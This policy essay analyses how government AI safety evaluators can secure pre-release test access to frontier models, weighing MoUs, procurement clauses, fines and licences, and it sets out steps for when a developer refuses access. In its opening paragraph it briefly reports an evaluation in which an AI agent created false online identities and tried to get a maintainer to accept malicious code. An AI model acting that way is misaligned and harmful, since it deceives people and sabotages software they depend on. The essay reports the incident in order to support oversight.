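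A British law would have to specify what AISI may test. eWeek raises the question of whether a duty to provide access would cover only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. It should cover both, because in the worst incident in AISI's July tests, an agent created false online identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, which a model without internet access could not have done.

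### The business secretary's objection

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing the day after Metreweli spoke. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he thinks a legal duty would be counter-productive and that Britain might find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also said that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that making those risks go away was "not as easy" as passing a law.

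Participants in this debate mix up two different losses. Reynolds was talking about British businesses and public services losing the use of new models. Officials also fear, according to a Guardian report that Constantin relays, that a new regulator could lead to AISI losing its early access to American systems. A developer could cause either loss without the other. For example, it could sell its models to British banks while refusing to give AISI early access, as it is free to do now.

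There is reasonable evidence of the first loss. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, studied 375 language models and found the delays that Smith cites, 7% in the UK and 11% in the EU. Euronews (2026) reports that regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. So Reynolds is right that developers sometimes respond to rules by holding products back.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that the UK never had to wait for the model ranked highest on a common index of ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked highest, but European programmers could build on the model from the start. Meta accounted for a disproportionate share of the delays, withholding or postponing about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays generally became less common, perhaps because companies had built proper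 compliance departments.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, caused most of the regulatory delays. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers found no strong evidence of delays caused by the AI Act. Britain kept a close copy of the GDPR, with large fines, when it left the EU, yet the best models were still released there on time.

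None of this proves that a testing duty would be harmless. The study appeared in June 2026, before the European Commission could enforce its power to evaluate models, and it counted commercial releases rather than access for evaluators. Developers may also object more to a month of government testing than to paperwork about personal data.

The evidence on AISI's early access is thinner and mixed. AISI lost access to models in September after a White House request, even though the access was voluntary and Britain had passed no law that could have provoked the request. But a statute might give an American administration that dislikes foreign regulation another reason to make the same request, and RUSI describes Washington's politics in this area as volatile.

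### What a country without the headquarters can compel

Byrne correctly answers Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, but that power secures less access than a British evaluator wants.

Suppose a law forbids anyone to supply a new frontier model in Britain until AISI has had it for four weeks. An American developer plans a worldwide launch on 1 March. It can comply by giving AISI the model at the start of February and launching everywhere on time. It can also comply by launching in the United States on 1 March, giving AISI the model that day and waiting until the end of the month to sell it in Britain. In the second case, AISI still tests the model before British customers use it, but criminals in other countries can use it to attack British networks from 1 March.

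The developer's choice will depend on money. If it earns $1 billion a year in Britain and the new model would raise this by 10%, a four-week delay in Britain alone would cost it about $8 million. That is a small price if the engineers who would support AISI are busy with a launch worth far more elsewhere. Never releasing the model in Britain would cost about $100 million a year, and more if customers moved to a rival.

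So a company with substantial British sales can credibly threaten to delay, but its threat to leave is much less believable. Leaving becomes more plausible if the market is small, if the duty reveals trade secrets, or if the developer expects other countries to copy the rule and wants to discourage them. It becomes less plausible when a competitor has accepted the same terms, because British firms can buy from that competitor instead. They would lose that alternative if every leading developer refused, whether by choice or because the US government told them to.

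Parliament could instead require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to give AISI each new model before releasing it anywhere. A developer that refused would risk its existing British business rather than a few weeks of extra sales. Courts could enforce fines against its British subsidiary, its offices and the money its customers owe it. Google DeepMind would be especially exposed because its headquarters are in London. But other governments would complain that Britain was controlling launches on their territory, and ministers would be reluctant to ban models already in use.

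A British fine would put little pressure on a Chinese company that publishes its weights and has no staff, sales or assets in Britain, so AISI would have to wait until the release to examine the model.

The developer in the example would have more to lose if Britain and the EU applied the same access rule, because launching first in the United States would mean losing sales in both markets. One shared test could also satisfy both evaluators. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, sees the "gravitational pull" of the European market as a way to shape how developers release models. Byrne's committee is also collecting evidence on an international AI safety convention, which it hopes Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law supports adopting common rules like these more than it supports having no rules.

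Delay would still harm defenders. Smith gives the example of a flaw that somebody found in October, using OpenAI's tools, in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate runs on 70% of websites. If attackers abroad had a stronger model a month before British security teams did, the testing rule would have made Britain less safe. Parliament could avoid most of that harm by letting named organisations, such as the National Cyber Security Centre and operators of essential services, use a new model while AISI was still testing it.

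## Which instruments hold when incentives change, and how to combine them

A developer may agree to testing when it has time to spare and refuse when a rival is about to launch. How well an instrument holds under such pressure depends on how much more the developer loses by refusing access than by granting it. No instrument holds in every situation, so an evaluator needs a combination. The right combination depends on where the developer has its headquarters and how much it sells in the evaluator's country.

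### The cost of refusing

A developer that thinks only about money will give access when

cost of access ≤ (chance of the sanction × size of the sanction) + goodwill lost by refusing

For the developer, the drawbacks of access include delay, the risk of leaks and the chance that a bad finding holds up the launch. Goodwill is what the developer expects to gain by staying on good terms with the evaluator, such as free expert testing, early warning of threats and a sympathetic hearing from officials.

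An MoU usually has no sanction, so it depends on goodwill alone. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, analysed agreements that no outsider enforces. Each party leaves if and only if it gains more by leaving now than the expected present value of staying. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, describe such agreements as common both within and between companies, so relying on one isn't naive. But its strength depends on how far ahead the developer looks. Suppose good relations with the evaluator are worth $125 million a year to the developer, after the cost of future tests. Goodwill is then worth $500 million if the developer counts on four more years of good relations, but only about $200 million if it looks 19 months ahead.

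Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and evaluators want four weeks of access to a model that is otherwise ready to launch. Each week of delay costs the developer $100 million, so giving access costs $400 million. The table covers each instrument separately and includes goodwill only for the MoU.

| Instrument | Expected cost of refusing | Does the developer give access? |
|---|---|---|
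| MoU, strong goodwill | $500 million | Yes |
| MoU, weak goodwill | $200 million | No |
| Procurement contract worth $200 million | $200 million | No |
| Fine of 3% of revenue, 70% chance of paying | $420 million | Yes |
| Fine of 3% of revenue, 50% chance of paying | $300 million | No |
| Fine of $1 million a day for 28 days | $28 million | No |
| Licence | $100 million for every week without one | Yes |

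The $200 million contract figure overstates the developer's loss, because a developer that loses the contract also saves the cost of doing the work. The 3% fine comes to $600 million, so it deters the developer only if the developer thinks the chance of paying is at least two in three. If payment comes two years later and the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, a 70% chance of a $600 million fine is worth about $347 million today, which is less than the cost of a four-week delay. A daily fine would have to be more than $14 million to match that cost.

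If a developer needs a licence to launch and refuses the test, after four weeks it has lost as much as the test would have cost, and it still has no licence.

Instruments that are too weak alone can work in combination. For example, weak goodwill and a 50% chance of the fine add up to $500 million, which is enough. The evaluator can also reduce the cost of access without new legislation. If it starts testing an early checkpoint while the developer finishes its own work, and only the last week delays the launch, access costs $100 million. Every instrument in the table except the daily fine is then strong enough.

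A developer that expects a bad finding has much more reason to refuse access. Suppose its own tests suggest a 50% chance that evaluators will find a problem that takes six weeks to fix. That adds $300 million to the cost of access, bringing it to $700 million, and only the licence gives the developer enough reason to comply at that cost. Weaker arrangements are therefore most likely to fail for the models that evaluators most need to see. But fear of lawsuits or a disaster also gives the developer a reason to grant access, since it may be glad to learn about a dangerous flaw before its customers do.

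Nobody can measure a real company's goodwill this precisely, and some executives support testing for reasons that have little to do with money. The model is more useful for predicting what will weaken an agreement than exactly when a developer will withdraw from it.

### Agreements backed by the threat of a law

A government without a sanction can threaten to legislate one. Environmental economists have studied this approach because many governments have used it to get companies to cut pollution. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a single firm. The two can always find an agreement that suits both, but the firm generally cuts more pollution when legislation is more likely. Similarly, an AI developer might offer evaluators three weeks of access if it expects a strict law, but only three days if it sees little chance of one.

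*Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) adds a non-binding agreement and a firm that lobbies the legislature, both of which fit AI testing well. If the firm breaks its promise, the regulator can only ask for a law. The firm therefore keeps its promise only if doing so costs no more than the discounted future costs of the law and of lobbying to soften it.

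Suppose a law would cost the developer in the example $1 billion two years from now. At a 10% discount rate, that is about $826 million today. If refusing access raises the chance of the law by 50 percentage points, refusing has an expected cost of $413 million and the developer cooperates. If refusing raises it by 40 points, the expected cost is $331 million and the developer refuses. Only the increase matters, so a law that is expected whether or not the developer refuses gives it no reason to cooperate now.

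Glachant also warns that a firm may sign an agreement it doesn't intend to keep, just to postpone legislation. *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007), the published version of the model, concludes that voluntary agreements can do better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. AI developers may well be effective lobbyists, but they probably discount the future heavily because they are racing to launch models every few months.

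In *Beyond Voluntary*, for example, Milor (2025) used the car industry's private archives to reconstruct how European carmakers came to promise lower carbon dioxide emissions from new cars. In 1997 their trade association offered a cut of 9.5% from 1995 levels by 2005, which the European Commission rejected as business as usual. In February 1998 the Commission showed the companies proposals for a directive that included financial penalties and bans on sales. Three weeks later the carmakers offered a 25% cut by 2008, which became the agreement.

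The threat got the Commission a much better promise, but the carmakers did not keep it. In 2005 an environmental group put the reduction at only 11.8%, and the gap closed only after the agreement ended in 2008 and binding rules replaced it. Milor cites research showing that such threats tend to weaken once an industry has its agreement, but a government can still carry them out. The EU replaced the carmakers' 2001 voluntary agreement on pedestrian safety with a directive within two years. A government that accepts an AI MoU instead of a law should keep a draft bill ready and set a date for deciding whether to introduce it.

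The carmakers had also insisted on a collective target and reported only combined figures, so outsiders could not easily tell which company was behind. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) examines the free-rider problem that collective targets create. If the threatened law would apply to the whole industry, each firm is tempted to let the others do the work that prevents it. An AI developer could likewise skip its tests and hope that its rivals' cooperation satisfied ministers. The threat should therefore apply only to the company that refuses, for example through a power to impose compulsory testing on that developer alone.

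A literature review by Bryden et al. (2012) similarly found that some of the most effective voluntary agreements imposed substantial penalties on companies that didn't join or broke their promises.

However, adding a legal fallback can weaken an informal agreement. *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation* (Gibbons, Baker and Murphy, 2022) shows that such an agreement can become impossible to sustain if the formal alternative is imperfect but tolerable, because neither side loses much by falling back on it. The British medicines levy briefly had this weakness when its statutory rate was lower than the voluntary one.

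The same economists suggest choosing formal terms that reduce the temptation to break the informal ones. For AI testing, this means putting the dates and the model version into law, since a developer is most tempted to change them just before launch. Frank advice from the developer's engineers is hard to define or enforce, so it can stay in the MoU.

### Five changes in incentives

In the next table, each instrument is initially strong enough to secure access that costs the developer $400 million. Honouring the MoU is worth $500 million in goodwill to the developer, the contract is now worth $500 million, and the developer expects a 70% chance of the 3% fine. The licence covers each new model and most of the developer's sales.

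| Change | MoU | Procurement contract | Statutory power with a fine | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer race | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| New owner or cash shortage | Fails | Holds if the company needs the money | Fails if payment is years away | Holds if it binds the new owner |
| Quarrel with the government | Fails | Fails | Doubtful, because the developer will fight in court | Holds unless a court suspends it |
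| Conflicting request from another government | Fails | Probably fails | Depends on which government can do more harm | The developer may skip that country |
| Government stops wanting tests | Lapses | Buyer waives the clause | Nobody uses the power | Officials waive the test, unless the law forbids it |

If a rival is close behind, a week's delay might cost $200 million instead of $100 million. Access then costs $800 million, and even a fine the developer was certain to pay would not be enough to secure it. A licence still works because refusing access also delays the launch. It also lowers the cost of accepting a test, because part of the loss from delay comes from customers switching to a rival, and the rival has to wait for its own test too.

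A cash shortage or a new owner can change which instruments influence a developer. A company that may run out of money next year puts little value on goodwill in four years' time and may not worry about a fine due in two years, but a government contract that pays every month becomes more valuable to it. A new owner with plenty of cash may decide that government work is not worth the trouble. The access terms should require the developer to notify the evaluator of a planned sale, and any licence should lapse unless the buyer accepts the same conditions.

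A developer in a public dispute with ministers has little goodwill left to lose, and either side may end the contract. The statutory power remains in force, but if expected litigation cuts the chance of the fine from 70% to 50%, the expected cost of refusing falls to only $300 million. A court may also suspect that officials are using the test to punish a critic. The evaluator can best protect itself by treating every developer alike. It can do this by setting test dates according to the launch schedule and having technical officials sign decisions instead of the minister in the dispute.

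**A conflicting request from another government.** Suppose the developer sees a 50% chance that its home government will retaliate if it gives a foreign evaluator access, and the retaliation would cost it $1 billion. That raises the expected cost of access by $500 million, from $400 million to $900 million. The foreign evaluator would need a huge fine to outweigh this, and the developer might leave its market instead. Governments have to settle such conflicts with each other, preferably before a launch is near.

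**The government may lose interest in testing.** Every instrument depends on officials who are willing to enforce it. Doubts about the government's interest can also weaken an agreement well before testing stops. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* (2017), which draws on evidence from four countries, argues that the regulator's commitment has to be credible because firms may have changed their technology or management to meet a target. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to build a secure testing room will want to know that the evaluator will still be around next year.

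Outsiders may not notice if a voluntary programme fades. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about its voluntary framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit. A law can address this by requiring the evaluator to test models, rather than only permitting it to, and by requiring a regular public list of new frontier models that shows which ones it tested. Rules that grant a licence automatically if the evaluator runs out of time need an exception for tests that never started. Otherwise a government could end testing by not staffing the evaluator.

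### Packages for three evaluators

All three packages use an MoU for the help that developers give best when they are willing. They differ in how they ensure that the test takes place.

| Term | Home country | Abroad, large market | Abroad, small market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a new model | Statute | Statute | MoU, plus an agreement with the home government |
| Minimum days before release | Licence for each model | Statute, with a fine on worldwide revenue | A test shared with a larger partner |
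| Model version, filters and query limits | Licence condition | Formal access decision for each model | Signed schedule for each model |
| Engineers' help and extra depth | MoU | MoU | MoU |
| Secrecy and publication | Statute, with a CRADA until it starts | Statute | Binding contract |
| Fix and retest after a bad result | Licence condition | Power to restrict sales | Purchasing contracts and rules for essential services |

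### The developer's home country

The government behind an evaluator such as CAISI can enforce its laws against the developer's headquarters, staff and servers, so requiring a licence for each new model would be the strongest instrument. If the law covered release anywhere in the world, the developer couldn't avoid it by launching abroad first. But a licence requirement needs new legislation, and CAISI should secure whatever access it can in the meantime.

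The US government should begin with its existing agreements and ask for a signed schedule for each model, if possible in a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), that fixes the dates, the version and the notice each side must give before leaving. The Office of Management and Budget could then require an access clause in large AI contracts, which would take months rather than years. Neither step would keep developers compliant in a close race, but each would make refusing harder while Congress debated a law.

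Congress had several stronger bills to consider by December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it would give the government its own access. The third bill, a revised FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in force, as the other two would. This is a change from the version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July.

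MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act both rely on private verifiers, while SAFE uses government evaluators. Combining SAFE's evaluators with MONITOR's approval requirement would give CAISI access and leave developers nothing to gain by refusing. Under SAFE, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed SAFE in June 2027, CAISI would have to rely on its existing agreements until December 2028, and should make sure none expires before then.

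Two other sources of information could help CAISI choose which models to test. The first is what developers publish under the California and New York laws, and under the Illinois law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with them. The second is the auditors that the six companies in the White House accord will have. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as part of a self-regulatory approach. Stan lists 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, as the date by which each company should have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls. A moral obligation adds some goodwill but no sanction. CAISI could still ask each company to let its auditor share findings with government testers, which would be a small burden on the company.

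A home-country evaluator is also the most vulnerable if its government stops wanting tests, because that government pays its staff. The duty to test and the public list of untested models should therefore be in the same law as the licence. Congress could also let another qualified body start the test if CAISI has not begun within, say, five days of getting access.

### A large market abroad

A large foreign jurisdiction such as the EU can threaten to block sales in its own market, but this gives it less influence over a launch than the size of that market suggests. Suppose the developer in the example makes 20% of its sales in the EU. If it launches elsewhere on time and delays only the European launch for four weeks of EU testing, it loses about $80 million. Delaying the worldwide launch for the same testing would cost it $400 million, so it will probably launch elsewhere first.

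If the fine is based on worldwide revenue, a 70% chance of a 3% fine still has an expected cost of $420 million, whatever share of sales comes from Europe. The law would have to require access before the model's first release anywhere and apply to every developer that sells frontier models in the EU. The current AI Act probably does not require this for a wholly new model.

Even a government with a large market can demand only so much before a developer is better off leaving. If the developer earns $1 billion a year in profit there and launches three models a year, a four-week delay to each launch would cost it $1.2 billion a year, more than its profit from that market. If the tests overlap with the developer's own preparations and delay each launch by only a week, they would cost it $300 million a year, and it should stay.

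The EU used its market this way with foreign carmakers. Japanese and Korean companies had not taken part in the original emissions talks and resisted the European target in 1999. Milor reports that they could "volunteer", comply with a directive or leave the European market. They agreed to the same limit and got one more year to meet it.

A government can sometimes also use access to its market to overcome another government's objection. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. China had long kept it from fully inspecting auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required American regulators to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row.

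The Chinese authorities signed a written protocol with the PCAOB on 26 August 2022. According to the National Law Review, PCAOB staff carried out inspections in Hong Kong from September to November to test whether the authorities would allow complete access, and in December the board decided that they had and withdrew its earlier finding of obstruction. Its chair said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB (2022)).

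The EU AI Office would do well to follow the same order, starting with a law that sets a clear penalty and a date, then agreeing with the other government on how inspections will work, and then carrying out a real test before declaring the problem solved. The PCAOB also reconsiders its finding every year, so a country that later blocks inspections restarts the countdown to the penalty. The comparison has limits, because Congress was threatening Chinese companies that wanted American investors, while Washington might respond to European pressure on American developers with tariffs or export controls.

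For now, the AI Office could use its existing power on an easier case, such as an update to a model already on sale in Europe. That would show developers what a formal access decision looks like and reveal practical problems before a tense launch. The office could also agree with CAISI on dates and shared results. It could then ask the EU's legislators for a clear right to test new models for a minimum number of days before release.

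### A small market abroad

Most countries cannot compel a global developer by themselves. Suppose a country accounts for 2% of a developer's sales, or $400 million a year, and $100 million of its annual profit. Withholding a new model there for four weeks would cost the developer about $8 million in profit. A fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would be $600 million, six times its annual profit in the country, so it might leave rather than pay. A country that passes a tough law first could therefore lose access to the model without its evaluators getting to test it.

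Such a country should concentrate on reducing the delay and expense of access for developers. If its evaluators work on the developer's own servers during the same weeks as CAISI, they don't delay the launch any further. The developer might still spend an extra $5 million on engineers and security, but it would accept that if it had modest goodwill toward the evaluator. The evaluator can earn this goodwill by offering something other testers lack, such as expertise in a regional language or intelligence about local hackers.

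A foreign evaluator can start with an MoU with the developer, because the two can sign one quickly. AISI's trouble in September 2026 shows why an MoU is not enough. The evaluator then needs, as soon as possible, an agreement with the developer's home government that allows both governments' evaluators to work at the same time. The agreement should also exempt the foreign evaluator's staff from any export controls on the model, name the officials who will settle disputes, and give them 24 hours to do it.

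Purchasing contracts come next. Several ministries, or several small countries, can buy together and include the same access clause. The country can also accept a larger partner's test if its own staff take part and see the results. It should leave legislation until last and keep it narrow, for example by binding customers such as hospitals and power companies, as Britain did with telecoms operators. A developer that refuses a test then loses some good customers but does not have to leave the market.

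Britain is a foreign market for most frontier developers, but Google DeepMind is based there. Parliament could require licences for releases by companies based in Britain, while ministers negotiated shared tests for foreign developers.

### On the day access is refused

The evaluator should decide in advance what counts as a refusal, because few developers will refuse outright. The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) is a useful example because it tells companies what conduct can count as obstruction, such as rejecting a proposed inspection date without a reasonable explanation. An AI version could list a login that still doesn't work two days after the start date, a filtered model supplied in place of an unfiltered one, a query limit that makes the agreed tests impossible, and a launch before the testing window closes. It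 should allow for accidents, such as a data centre failure.

When a refusal comes, the evaluator can do five things the same day.

1. Get the facts in writing, including which model the refusal covers, which dates and why. If the news came by telephone, an email can record it.
2. Offer a solution that fits the reason. If engineers are busy, the evaluator can begin with an early checkpoint. If the company fears leaks, the evaluator can work at its offices. If another government has asked it to refuse, the evaluator's ministers should call that government, because the developer can't resolve the conflict alone.
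3. Send a formal notice even if talks are going well, since a contract or statute may start its deadlines only when the notice arrives.
4. Ask the developer to keep the exact version it plans to launch, along with its own test results, so that evaluators can still examine them later.
5. Tell everyone who holds another instrument, such as the contracting officer, the licensing authority and partner evaluators abroad.

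The notice can be short:

> Under section 4 of our agreement, you were to give us access to the launch candidate by 9 a.m. on 15 February. We do not have it. Please provide it by 5 p.m. on 16 February, or explain in writing why you cannot. Please also keep a copy of the launch candidate. If we do not have access by then, we will ask the contracting officer to withhold payment and will tell ministers that the test has not taken place.

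An evaluator should threaten only what it can and will do. In the developer's home country, if launching requires a licence, the evaluator needs only to confirm that the developer has no permission to launch. If the model falls under the EU AI Act, the EU AI Office could serve a formal access decision and prepare interim measures. An evaluator in a small country should spend the first day calling the developer's home government and the evaluator's own partners, then use whatever payment terms its country's ministries have with the developer.

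If the refusal continues the next day, the lawyers should apply for any urgent order available, and the contracting officer should withhold payment. The evaluator should shorten its test plan and test for the most dangerous abilities first, in case the developer offers three days of access at the last minute. It can accept those days, but should state in writing that accepting them does not mean it agrees they satisfy the full duty.

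If the model launches untested, the evaluator should begin testing the public version within hours, using accounts it opened beforehand. It should also state publicly that it did not test the model before release, unless secrecy terms prevent this. The government can advise hospitals, banks and power companies to wait for the results before installing the model. This advice needs no new legal power and may reduce the developer's early sales.

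The evaluator should still pursue the original breach after the launch, even if the late test finds nothing wrong, because other developers will notice how it responds. If one unpunished refusal lowers their estimate of the chance of a fine from 70% to 50%, the expected penalty in the example falls from $420 million to $300 million, and the next developer has a reason to refuse too.
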